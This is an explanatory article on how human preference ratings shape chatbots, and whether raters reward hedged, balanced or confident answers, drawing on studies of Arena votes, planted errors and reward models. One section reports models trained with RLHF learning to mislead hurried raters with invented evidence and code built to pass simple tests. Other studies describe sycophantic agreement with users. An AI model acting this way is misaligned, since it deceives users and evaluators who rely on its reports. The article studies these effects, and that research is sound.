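# Do human raters prefer hedged, balanced-sounding answers on contested questions?

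## What does a preference rating record, and what counts as answering a contested question?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that generate text. Companies train these models partly on human preferences. People read two or more answers to the same request and pick the one they think is better, and the company trains the model to write more answers like the ones they picked. A careful reader can check which answer to a sum or a coding problem is right, but many questions can't be checked this way. Informed people disagree about abortion law, carbon taxes, and whether firstborn children grow up different from their siblings. Someone comparing two answers to such a question may go by how sure an answer sounds, how fair it seems, whether it agrees with them, or whether it tells them anything.

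A common suspicion is that raters, the people who make these judgements, like answers that hedge and present both sides, whether or not those answers address the question. If that were true, training would teach models to avoid taking a position. The suspicion combines several claims, and separating them requires being clear about what a rating records and what counts as answering a contested question.

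### From votes to a trained model

In the training method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one or more models write answers to a prompt, the text a user types, and a rater chooses between the answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write each record as a prompt, two answers and a label for the winner. A collection of such records is called preference data. Its contents depend on which prompts people wrote and which answers the models produced, as well as on the raters' tastes. If both answers to every abortion question in a collection are neutral, no number of votes on those pairs can show whether raters like neutrality. Movva and colleagues therefore separate measurable preferences, the ways in which the paired answers differ, from expressed preferences, the differences that predict which answer wins.

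The rater may be a paid annotator with written instructions, or a visitor to a public site such as Arena, where users compare answers from two models and vote. Rating scales also vary. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a five-point scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only the winner. The training data then doesn't distinguish a rater who slightly prefers the tidier tone of answer A from one who is appalled by a falsehood in answer B. Lambert also points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, because the rater only picked the better of two answers and both may have been wrong. A rater may likewise choose a noncommittal answer because the other one was a rant.

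The next step turns the choices into scores. A reward model takes in a prompt x and an answer y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). The developer fits it with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula, and then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so no particular score marks an answer as good enough.

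A single preference rating combines many factors. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among them, along with the annotator's culture and the design of the rating screen. A high score for an answer on gun control might reflect any of these.

### Choices and approval scores

Some researchers have raters judge each answer alone. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed people answers on political issues and had them respond to statements such as "I approve of this AI response" on a five-point scale. The approval score is the average response, with strong disagreement counted as 0, disagreement as 0.25, and so on up to 1 for strong agreement. This is not the share of people who approve, since the score is 0.75 if everyone picks "agree" and also if three quarters strongly agree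 and the rest strongly disagree. Those outcomes are very different on a divisive issue, which is a good reason to report the score separately for each side, as Stray and colleagues do.

Approval scores and pairwise choices can give different results even when raters' opinions are the same. Suppose half of the raters favour a higher minimum wage and half oppose it. Each rater gives 0.8 to an answer that argues their own side, 0.4 to one that argues the other side, and 0.7 to one that lays out both. The both-sides answer averages 0.7, while each one-sided answer averages 0.6. But if raters choose between the both-sides answer and the one in favour of a rise, supporters pick the one-sided answer, opponents pick the both-sides answer, and the vote is tied. Whether a study finds that raters prefer balance can therefore depend on which measure it uses.

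### How to read a feature weight

A reward model can predict choices without giving any account of them. To find out what raters reward, researchers describe the answers by their features and estimate how much each feature helps to predict the winner. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs among them. They then fitted this model:

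Pr(A chosen) = σ(Σ αᵢφᵢ)

Here φᵢ is +1 if answer A shows feature i more than answer B, −1 if B shows it more, and 0 if neither does. The weight αᵢ measures how strongly feature i is associated with winning. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with a weighted list of features in place of the reward model's opaque score.

Suppose, using made-up weights, that "sets out both sides" has a weight of 0.2 and truthfulness has a weight of 0.3. If answer A sets out both sides, answer B does not, and they match on everything else in the checklist, A wins with probability σ(0.2), or about 55%. The feature multiplies A's odds of winning by e^0.2, or roughly 1.22. If A is also less truthful than B, the sum is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and A's chance of winning drops to about 47.5%. The same weight changes the probability less when one answer is already strongly favored. If the other features add up to 2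 in A's favor, A would win 88% of the time anyway, and setting out both sides adds only about two percentage points.

Because the effect depends on the rest of the pair, Movva and colleagues report an average, which they call the change in win-rate. It is the difference between A's predicted chance of winning when A shows more of a feature and its chance when B shows more, with the difference in length between the answers held fixed. Controlling for length matters here because raters in many datasets favour longer answers, and answers that cover both sides tend to be long. The figures need converting before they can be compared with those of Sharma and colleagues. In an otherwise even pair, a weight of 0.2 gives A a 55% chance of winning when A has the feature and a 45% chance when B has it. In the style of Sharma and colleagues, this result would be reported as 55%, and in the style of Movva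 and colleagues, as a change of about ten points.

None of these numbers shows that the feature caused the choice. Suppose hedged answers come mostly from weaker models, which also make more mistakes. If the checklist omits mistakes, the analysis will attribute their effect to hedging. Overlapping features cause a related problem. Sharma and colleagues had one feature for matching beliefs the user stated outright and another for matching beliefs the user only implied, and they reported the combined effect because the separate estimates might be unreliable. This problem is at least as serious for balance, because an answer that gives both sides will often also sound neutral, use more hedges and withhold an opinion, and a regression may have too little information to separate the effects of these features.

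Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them, and that a language model can learn a feature from the data either way. So the correlations help predict what training might produce. To learn what people like, researchers have to write two versions of an answer that differ in one respect and see which one raters prefer.

### What kind of disagreement is it?

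People dispute questions for different reasons, and what makes a good answer depends on the reason. Whether to tax carbon emissions is largely a value dispute, because two people could accept the same forecasts and still disagree about how much cost to impose now to benefit later generations. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose policy questions like this and left out questions such as whether climate change is occurring.

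An open empirical question is one that evidence could in principle answer but has not yet fully answered. *DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 2,941 debatable questions, gives the example of whether birth order influences personality. It pairs each question with several partial answers, each written from one point of view. One answer on birth order, based on large national panels from the United States, Great Britain and Germany, is that it has no meaningful effect on the "Big Five", the broad traits that personality psychologists commonly measure. Another is that firstborns score higher on intelligence tests. Both can be true, so a helpful reply could report little sign of an effect on the broad traits and some sign of one on test scores, instead of presenting the two answers as opposing views.

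Part of the public also disputes some settled facts. For example, human activity is warming the climate, and a reply that gives equal space to denying this misinforms the reader, even if it is courteous. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, list this "both-sidesism" among the drawbacks of presenting many viewpoints. The problem is easy to overlook when every question in a dataset is labeled "debatable". Xu and colleagues illustrate their method with a diagram about how crop circles form, and one of the two viewpoints in it is that extraterrestrials made them.

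Stray and colleagues doubt that facts and values can be separated so neatly, because people's values affect which sources they trust, and learning what a policy does can change what they want from it. They suspect that most factual disputes are really about sources and interpretation. They may well be right about how people argue, but we can still ask whether more evidence would settle a particular claim, and the answer affects whether a balanced response to that claim is appropriate.

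### Five replies to one question

Whether to raise the minimum wage is partly an empirical question about how a given rise would affect jobs, hours and prices, and partly a question of values about how to weigh better pay for some workers against lost work for others. A user who types "Should the minimum wage be raised?" might get any of the following invented answers.

| Reply | Example | Answers "Should it be raised?" | Answers "What are the arguments?" |
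|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided verdict | Yes. Full-time work should pay enough to live on, and a higher floor helps those who earn least. | Yes | Only for one side |
| Both sides with a reasoned verdict | A rise lifts pay for people who keep their hours, but it can cost jobs where local wages are low. That favours a moderate rise over a steep one, unless you think no pay gain is worth a lost job. | Yes | Yes |
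| Both sides without a verdict | Supporters point to living costs and low pay. Opponents point to lost jobs and higher prices. Reasonable people weigh these differently. | No | Yes |
| Vague reply full of hedges | This is a complex issue, and the effects may depend on a range of factors. | No | No |
| Open refusal | I don't give opinions on political questions. | No | No |

The one-sided verdict counts as an answer even if it is badly argued or false. A conditional verdict also counts, such as "Yes, if low pay worries you more than job losses; otherwise no." From it, the user learns what the decision depends on and can still choose which value matters more.

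The third reply is the difficult one because whether it answers the question depends on what the user wanted. It is a complete answer for a student who wants arguments for a class debate, but a voter who wants to know which side has the better case learns only what the sides are. The user's wording fits either purpose, so a rater has to guess which one was meant. There is still a serious case for withholding a verdict. Stray and colleagues argue that questions that depend on contested values have no single objective answer, and that a source trusted by people on every side is worth having. That is a reason for a chatbot to withhold its verdict on the value question, even though doing so leaves the voter's question unanswered. It is a weaker reason for silence on the empirical part, where the reply could at least report how strong the evidence on job losses is.

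Xu and colleagues propose that a good answer covers diverse perspectives and acknowledges the dispute. A reply could meet both criteria without giving a verdict. Stray and colleagues commissioned balanced answers of this type for their study. The answers give each side a short paragraph and end with a sentence on trade-offs and reasonable disagreement, so anyone who approves of them is approving of balance without a verdict.

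The fourth reply is empty because it makes no claim for its hedges to qualify. A hedged reply can still be an answer, as in "A moderate rise would probably do more good than harm." The vague reply is evasive because it looks like a response but has no content. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar behavior, which they call avoidance. For example, a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and the model replies with the ages of the children who attend them. They rate avoidance as less clear than refusal but more useful, since the user gets some information. The vague reply on the minimum wage contains no information, so it is doubtful that it is more useful than a refusal. An open refusal does not answer the question either, but the user knows to look elsewhere.

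The suspicion about fence-sitting can now be split into claims that evidence could bear out or refute separately.

1. Style outweighs correctness: raters choose the answer with the more appealing manner even when the other is more accurate.
2. Raters reward balance: on a contested question, an answer that sets out the main positions does better than one that argues a single side.
3. Raters reward balance even without an answer: the both-sides reply does well with people who wanted a verdict and did not get one.

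## How much does correctness count in raters' choices?

The broadest of the three claims is that raters prefer a better-sounding answer to a more accurate one. This is hard to test on contested questions, because few of them have an agreed correct answer. So most of the evidence comes from ordinary requests, where researchers can identify which answer contains a mistake and check whether raters chose it less often.

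### What a mistake costs in votes

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, took their votes from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They dropped ties and multi-turn conversations, then sampled 5,240 pairs of answers so that no single kind of request would dominate. The sample included 400 pairs of answers to unsafe requests, 820 each from knowledge questions and a leftover category, and 400 from each of eight other kinds, such as coding, advice and exam questions.

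Li and colleagues drew up a list of 29 properties and had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, label both answers in every pair. The model listed each mistake it found and graded it as minor, moderate or severe. A minor error barely affects the answer's overall correctness, a moderate one does affect it, and a severe one makes the answer "totally wrong". They then fitted the same kind of regression as Sharma and colleagues, separately for each kind of request.

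If two answers match on everything else, the one with fewer severe errors has a 62.86% chance of winning the human vote. The chance is 52.45% for the answer with fewer moderate errors and 49.01%, or about even, for the one with fewer minor errors. The effect of severe errors would be about 26 points when expressed as a change in win rate, the measure Movva and colleagues use. That is a large effect, but the answer with more severe errors still wins 37% of the time.

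Li and colleagues also had 32 language models choose between the same answers. For GPT-4-Turbo, the three figures are 76.19% for severe errors, 58.00% for moderate and 50.11% for minor. Li and colleagues conclude that humans are less sensitive to errors than advanced models. But on severe errors, only GPT-4-Turbo did much better than the human voters, who were close to the 65.27% scored by the best of the other 31 models.

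Voters' preferences differed by kind of request. Having fewer severe errors was among the three properties they favoured most for exam questions and knowledge questions, but not for advice or coding. Its absence for coding is surprising, since faulty code usually fails when run. For advice, voters favoured answers that seemed rich in information, were long and had tidy formatting. GPT-4-Turbo rated "rich information" on first impression and was told to ignore whether the information was accurate. In the category closest to contested questions, which covers chitchat and value judgements, voters favoured length most, then friendliness, then fewer severe errors.

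### Can a model label the errors?

All of these figures depend on GPT-4-Turbo's labels. Four of the paper's authors checked the labels on 50 pairs of answers. They agreed with 160 (85%) of the 188 errors the model had listed and found no missed errors in 90 of the 100 answers. Those rates are respectable, but the checkers were grading their own project's labels and working from a list the model had already made.

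In a fully labelled example in the appendix, a user asks for a one-day Paris itinerary with vegan meals and no museums. One answer wrongly describes two restaurants as vegan bakeries, and GPT-4-Turbo graded one of these mistakes severe and the other moderate. It also counted the suggestion of a museum visit as an error because it contradicts the request. So "errors" here include failures to follow instructions as well as false statements, and the distinction between severe and moderate is loose.

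Wrong labels of this kind usually make an effect look smaller than it is. If GPT-4-Turbo marks the accurate answer as the faulty one in some pairs, a voter who correctly rejects the real error will look indifferent to errors. Wrong labels also distort the comparison with GPT-4-Turbo's own choices. Where the model labels a true statement false, it is likely to vote against that answer too, so its choices will match its labels even when both are wrong. This probably explains part of the gap between 62.86% and 76.19%. Li and colleagues also excluded pairs where GPT-4-Turbo reported that it couldn't reliably check the facts, and voters may well have had the most trouble with those pairs too.

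Li and colleagues detected no penalty for minor errors, but a small one may still exist. Their regression starts by assuming that each weight is close to zero and adjusts it only as far as the data support. The scale of that assumption is a weight of 0.1, equivalent to a 52.5% chance of winning, which is almost exactly the result for moderate errors. Minor errors were also scarce, at 0.23 per answer against 0.61 moderate ones, so there was little evidence to move their weight away from zero.

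### Admitted limits and supported stances

Voters disliked answers that admitted limits more than answers with almost any kind of mistake. Li and colleagues sorted the pairs into 16 overlapping groups, by kind of request and by features such as whether the user expressed an opinion. In 14 of them, "admits limits" is among the three properties voters liked least. The exceptions are exam questions and functional writing, such as emails and job applications. The rankings are shown in bar charts without printed values, but Li and colleagues describe the dislike as clearest for unsafe requests and for the chitchat and value-judgement category. They interpret this as a sign that users want every request dealt with, including the unsafe ones.

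Under this definition, an answer admits limits if it states that the model can't do something, such as look up current information, or that it made a mistake. That is closer to an open refusal or an apology than to a hedge about the evidence. "Economists disagree about how many jobs a rise would cost" wouldn't count, because it admits no limit of the model. The result therefore shows that voters dislike being turned away, but it provides very little evidence about whether they dislike measured wording.

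In the same paper, Li and colleagues tested for a causal effect in a small trial. They instructed four models to write answers with the properties human voters liked most for that kind of request, or with those they liked least. Two of them then judged the answers to 80 requests against reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo. Asking for the least-liked properties lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate from 23.75% to 3.75% and GPT-4-Turbo's from 50% to 35%. Asking for the most-liked properties raised no model's win rate by more than 3.75 points. Admitting limits probably caused much of the drop, since it appears on so many of the least-liked lists, but each instruction combined three properties and the trial can't separate their effects.

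Among the 388 pairs where the user had expressed a stance, the property voters favoured most was support for that stance. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy. The Paris example suggests that some of these cases are more benign, because GPT-4-Turbo recorded the wish for vegan food as a "subjective stance", and an answer that supports that wish does what the user asked.

### Errors that the researchers planted

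Labelling errors is less of a problem when researchers introduce them deliberately. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. Some were correct, some had minor errors such as made-up names or wrong numbers, and some had major errors. The researchers reviewed every answer by hand and edited those that didn't follow the instructions. The major errors were obvious, such as advice to manage stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing.

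Wu and Aji had 377 crowd workers and 20 people they call experts compare the versions. The crowd workers, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had to wait 20 seconds before submitting each choice. Each of the 20 experts had a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Elo follows the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, with a tie counted as half a win.

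| Answer | Crowd workers' rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, about 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Both groups barely penalise a single minor error. Against an answer with one, the correct answer has an expected score of 52% among crowd workers and 54% among experts. Experts penalise major errors much more than crowd workers do. Against an equally long answer full of major errors, the correct answer scores 59% with crowd workers and 83% with experts. When the answer with major errors is long and the correct one is short, crowd workers prefer the wrong answer, which scores 58% with them and 31% with experts.

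Some crowd workers probably clicked at random, which would push their ratings towards the middle. But random clicking would have hidden the effect of length as well, and crowd workers still gave the long correct answer an expected score of 67% over the short correct one, close to the experts' 68%. Raters can see how long an answer is without checking anything, which isn't true of its accuracy.

Wu and Aji also asked people to rate accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. If crowd workers had noticed the mistakes but cared more about detail, they should still have given the flawed answers clearly lower ratings for accuracy. But the short answer with major errors scored 955 on accuracy, barely below the 963 for the short correct answer. So these workers seem to have missed the errors or not looked for them, rather than noticed and forgiven them.

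The experts' ratings are less precise than the crowd's. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so each version's rating is based on a few dozen comparisons. The questions were also easy and needed no specialist knowledge. On harder questions, a master's degree in another subject might not help much.

### Raters who are paid to be right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked raters whether an answer was correct rather than which answer they preferred. Raters earned more for judging correctly, so they had a strong reason to look for mistakes.

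Wen and colleagues compared answers from before and after RLHF on 250 reading questions and 250 programming questions. In the reading task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases. For reading, the researchers trained against two reward models, one built from Chatbot Arena votes and one from people's judgements on the same kind of task. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train on, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which is similar to how their raters checked code.

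| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements on the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares how convincing the wrong answers were. In one of the reading conditions, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

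The trained model was more persuasive partly because it argued better. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easy to spot. Afterwards, its false arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked more plausible. In programming, its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that raters wrote. Wen and colleagues checked whether raters had become less careful and found that they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers trained against true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers fooled people far less often, so the flaw lay in the reward signal.

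The models were small, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Three minutes is too short to read a passage of that length properly, so the result is about hurried people judging hard material. That still describes much preference data fairly well, since Wen and colleagues estimate that many anonymous voters spend around a minute.

These raters wanted the truth but missed it, which is a different problem from preferring charm to truth. More time, access to sources or better-informed raters could help when raters miss an error, but not when they notice it and don't mind. The votes don't record which of these happened, so a reward model trained on them will give the wrong answer a high score in either case.

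### Length and formatting

If Arena's voters like long answers with plenty of bullet points, a developer can climb the rankings by training a model to write them. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced "style control" to separate the effect of style on votes from that of content (LMSYS, 2024). It measures each answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items.

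The idea is to add these to the formula that ranks the models. In simplified form:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γₖdₖ)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, dₖ is the difference between their answers in style feature k, and γₖ is how much that feature sways voters. The fit estimates the strengths and the γₖ together. If a model wins mostly when its answers are longer, the fit attributes some of its wins to length and lowers its estimated strength. The style-controlled ranking uses only the strengths.

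Arena reports that the smaller models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On the hardest prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied OpenAI's top model for first place. So some small models had been doing well partly because of how their answers looked.

This adjustment removes the effects of length, headings, bold and lists, but leaves those of tone, confidence, flattery and everything else a voter might respond to, so what remains can't be treated as correctness. The adjustment may also remove too much, because a longer answer sometimes wins by containing something useful that the short one left out. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later expanded the adjustment to include the number of emojis and a five-step scale of emotional tone, from very negative to very positive.

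### What raters write about their choices

Researchers can also ask raters to explain their choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released what they believe was the first open, general-purpose preference dataset with reasons written by the human raters. Most pairs had three to five paid annotators. They first scored each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better answer and wrote a justification. They could not call a tie between two acceptable answers.

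The order of these steps affects what we can infer from the raters' reasons, because someone who has just scored two answers for correctness has correctness in mind when explaining the choice. A justification that mentions accuracy is good evidence that the rater regards accuracy as a proper reason for preferring an answer. It is weaker evidence that a false statement would have changed the vote, especially one the rater didn't notice. For example, one of Wen and colleagues' raters endorsed a wrong answer with the comment "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The comment suggests that the rater valued evidence, but the model had made the statistics up.

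The annotators' final preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness scores between the two answers. Yet in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still leaned consistently towards one of them, so their choices reflected something that the score missed.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model to write a justification before naming the winner. It picked the agreed winner in 88.1% of cases on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, compared with 90.0% for a version trained only to name the winner. This may be because writing paragraphs is harder to learn than picking a number. It may also be because the written reasons didn't fully account for the choices, since a full account might be expected to help.

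### Newer models

Every direct measurement above dates from 2023 or 2024, and the models that wrote the answers are far behind those in use now. The influence of presentation still concerns people who run rankings. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which ranked GPT-5 Chat first and Claude Opus 4.1 second in September 2025, adjusts its votes for length, formatting and loading time. These adjustments don't measure how much a factual error reduces an answer's chance of being chosen.

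Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in making volunteer votes look bad, describes an Arena voter who chose a confident answer that treated a 9-inch round cake pan as equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. This fairly illustrates an error that takes ten seconds to find with a calculator, but one vote doesn't show how often voters choose such answers.

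The obvious test would be to repeat Li and colleagues' analysis on today's answers, using a stronger model to find the errors. That model's labels would need checking as carefully as the voters' choices. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which compares differently styled versions of the same scientific idea, reports that writing style sways model judges too. A model could not replace the voters either. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares human and model choices with length held fixed, and finds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives about four percentage points less credit than humans do for fulfilling a sensitive request instead of refusing it.

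Better models could change this result in either direction. They make fewer gross mistakes, so fewer votes should go to plainly wrong answers. But their remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, and raters have penalized that kind least.

Raters probably already have trouble spotting errors in answers to contested questions. If a reply on the minimum wage misstates what research has found about job losses, the error isn't obvious, and few raters will know the research. Raters penalize severe errors but hardly penalize small ones, so the claim that style beats correctness is too strong for mistakes they can see. It is much more plausible for the mistakes that a typical answer on a disputed policy would contain, because the rater has little to judge by except how the answer reads.

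## Does confident wording raise ratings, and does hedging lower them?

Raters who can't check an answer's claims about job losses can still judge how confident it sounds. People often treat confidence as a sign of competence, a shortcut psychologists call the confidence heuristic. If raters do this with AI answers, hedged answers will lose votes for their tone even when their caution is justified. That would be evidence against the suspicion that raters like noncommittal answers, at least when those answers say "I'm not sure".

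### What an overall score leaves out

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two studies of how crowd workers score model-written text. The first used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written versions from the source datasets.

One group of workers checked every text for ten kinds of error: refusing a reasonable request, getting facts wrong, misrepresenting the request, self-contradiction, irrelevance, repetition, bad formatting, bad grammar or spelling, harmful content, and exceeding a chatbot's role. A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Using separate groups matters because looking for errors changes how people score. When the error-checkers also gave overall scores, their scores followed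 the errors more closely than the other group's did.

Hosking and colleagues then used a Lasso regression to estimate how much each error lowers the overall score. It chooses the weights wᵢ that make this sum as small as possible:

prediction error + α Σ |wᵢ|

The weight wᵢ is the expected drop in the score when error i is present, and α (set to 0.01) controls how strongly the method penalizes large weights. An error that adds almost nothing to the prediction gets a weight of exactly zero.

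Refusal had the largest weight in the regression. Factual errors and misrepresentations had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error had no weight, but they were also the rarest, so the regression had few cases from which to estimate their effect. The category for exceeding a chatbot's role, which included giving opinions, appeared in fewer than 1% of the texts. The study therefore can't show whether raters mind a chatbot that takes a side.

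Raters may care more about factual errors than the low weight suggests, because inconsistent labels make an error's effect look smaller. Agreement between error-checkers was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Factual errors are harder to spot than refusals, since finding a wrong date takes a search. General impressions of a text also affected the labels. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that a model had written for a different request. Workers almost always scored it lower, as they should, but they also reported more factual errors in it, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request.

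### The same tasks in a timid voice and a bold one

For the second study, five models wrote 1,500 texts for the same kinds of task, some under hidden instructions about tone or complexity. One instruction was to sound "cautious, defensive and uncertain", as if the model didn't know the topic. Another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively, as if you are very knowledgeable about the topic". Two more were to use simple language and to use complex language. One group of people again gave overall scores and another marked errors, while a third rated how assertive and how complex each text was.

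A change of tone can also change the real number of errors, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the texts themselves. These rates leave out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Texts with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Texts with factual errors, according to the researchers | Texts that misrepresent the request, according to crowd workers | Texts that misrepresent the request, according to the researchers |
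|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowd workers reported factual errors about a third as often in assertive texts as in cautious ones, but the researchers found about twice as many errors in the assertive texts. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have caught more of the errors than they did.

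The researchers were not neutral experts, because they knew what they expected to find and could easily recognise a timid text. They also had only about 60 texts in each of five conditions, so their error rates rest on roughly seven faulty texts in the cautious group and fifteen in the assertive one. The crowd workers judged about five times as many texts. Even if the true error rates were identical, the workers' reported rates would differ threefold between the two tones, which is good evidence that tone affected their judgement.

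Texts written under the cautious instruction had the lowest overall scores. The assertive instruction raised scores only slightly compared with no instruction, and by less than the cautious instruction lowered them. Across the texts, quality correlated more strongly with assertiveness (0.68) than with complexity (0.53).

The 0.68 does not measure how much a confident tone raises ratings. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, since an answer may sound assertive because it is good. The wording of the question makes this more likely, because raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, and it's hard to find an answer persuasive while thinking it bad.

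The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusal was the error that lowered ratings most in the first study. Some texts that weren't refusals also failed to do the task. When the request was for a sloe gin recipe, the cautious reply from Cohere's Command 52B disclaimed knowledge of sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin, while the one from Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat recommended consulting a licensed distiller. A rater might mark these replies down because the recipe is missing, rather than because the wording is cautious. So the experiment is better evidence that confidence hides errors than that modest wording lowers scores. It also involved no contested questions, because a recipe or a product description has no opposing sides to set out.

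Hosking and colleagues offer some early evidence on whether RLHF makes models sound more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. The models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to RLHF, but Command 52B's results show that a model can get good quality ratings while sounding less assertive.

### A mild dislike in the data and a strong one in the reward model

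Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against hedging in existing preference data. They searched four open datasets for "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain it's". One was Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, where Movva and colleagues also found a dislike of uncertainty. Another has "synthetic" in its title, which suggests not all the choices came from people.

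Weakeners appear in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, so a text with a weakener won about 47% of the time. In direct comparisons, texts with weakeners won 8% less often than texts with strengtheners and 9% less often than plain texts, which have neither. Plain texts also did slightly better than texts with strengtheners. Raters therefore had a small bias against expressions of doubt but didn't reward expressions of certainty, which fits the lopsided effect Hosking and colleagues found.

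This comparison doesn't hold length or accuracy fixed, and accuracy matters because a model's hedges carry some information about whether it is right. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions, using a range of prompts, most of which asked the model to express its confidence. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, so a rater who knew nothing about the subject would often do well to pick the more confident answer. The same rule may work badly on political claims. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, used political statements that PolitiFact had already fact-checked. They found only a weak relationship between how assertive a model's explanation sounded and the probability the model assigned to its verdict.

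Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, that was trained on the four datasets. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of X?" with short replies built on openings such as "I think it's". Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82 and replies with weakeners −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged replies means a 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred. The raters' own choices showed no preference that strong. The gap might be smaller for full answers, since the test replies were only a few words long, but training a language model against such scores would strongly discourage hedging.

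Its effects may already show up in trained models. Zhou and colleagues compared models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families before and after RLHF. The models used more weakeners than strengtheners before RLHF, and more strengtheners than weakeners after it.

### People use hedges well and still hold them against the system

People can dislike hedges and still heed them. In another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI agent's replies. They could rely on the agent or look the answer up. They relied on it almost 90% of the time when the opening was confident, but looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it was hedged. They relied on the agent nearly as often when the opening was plain as when it was confident, so a model that never hedges sounds sure of every answer.

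Other participants played 50 rounds with complete answers and feedback. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin hedged only wrong answers, players soon learned to rely on almost all the confident answers and almost none of the hedged ones. Players who saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds made the right decision in 86% of the later rounds, even though the wording was reliable again, compared with 98% for players who had seen five hedged correct answers instead.

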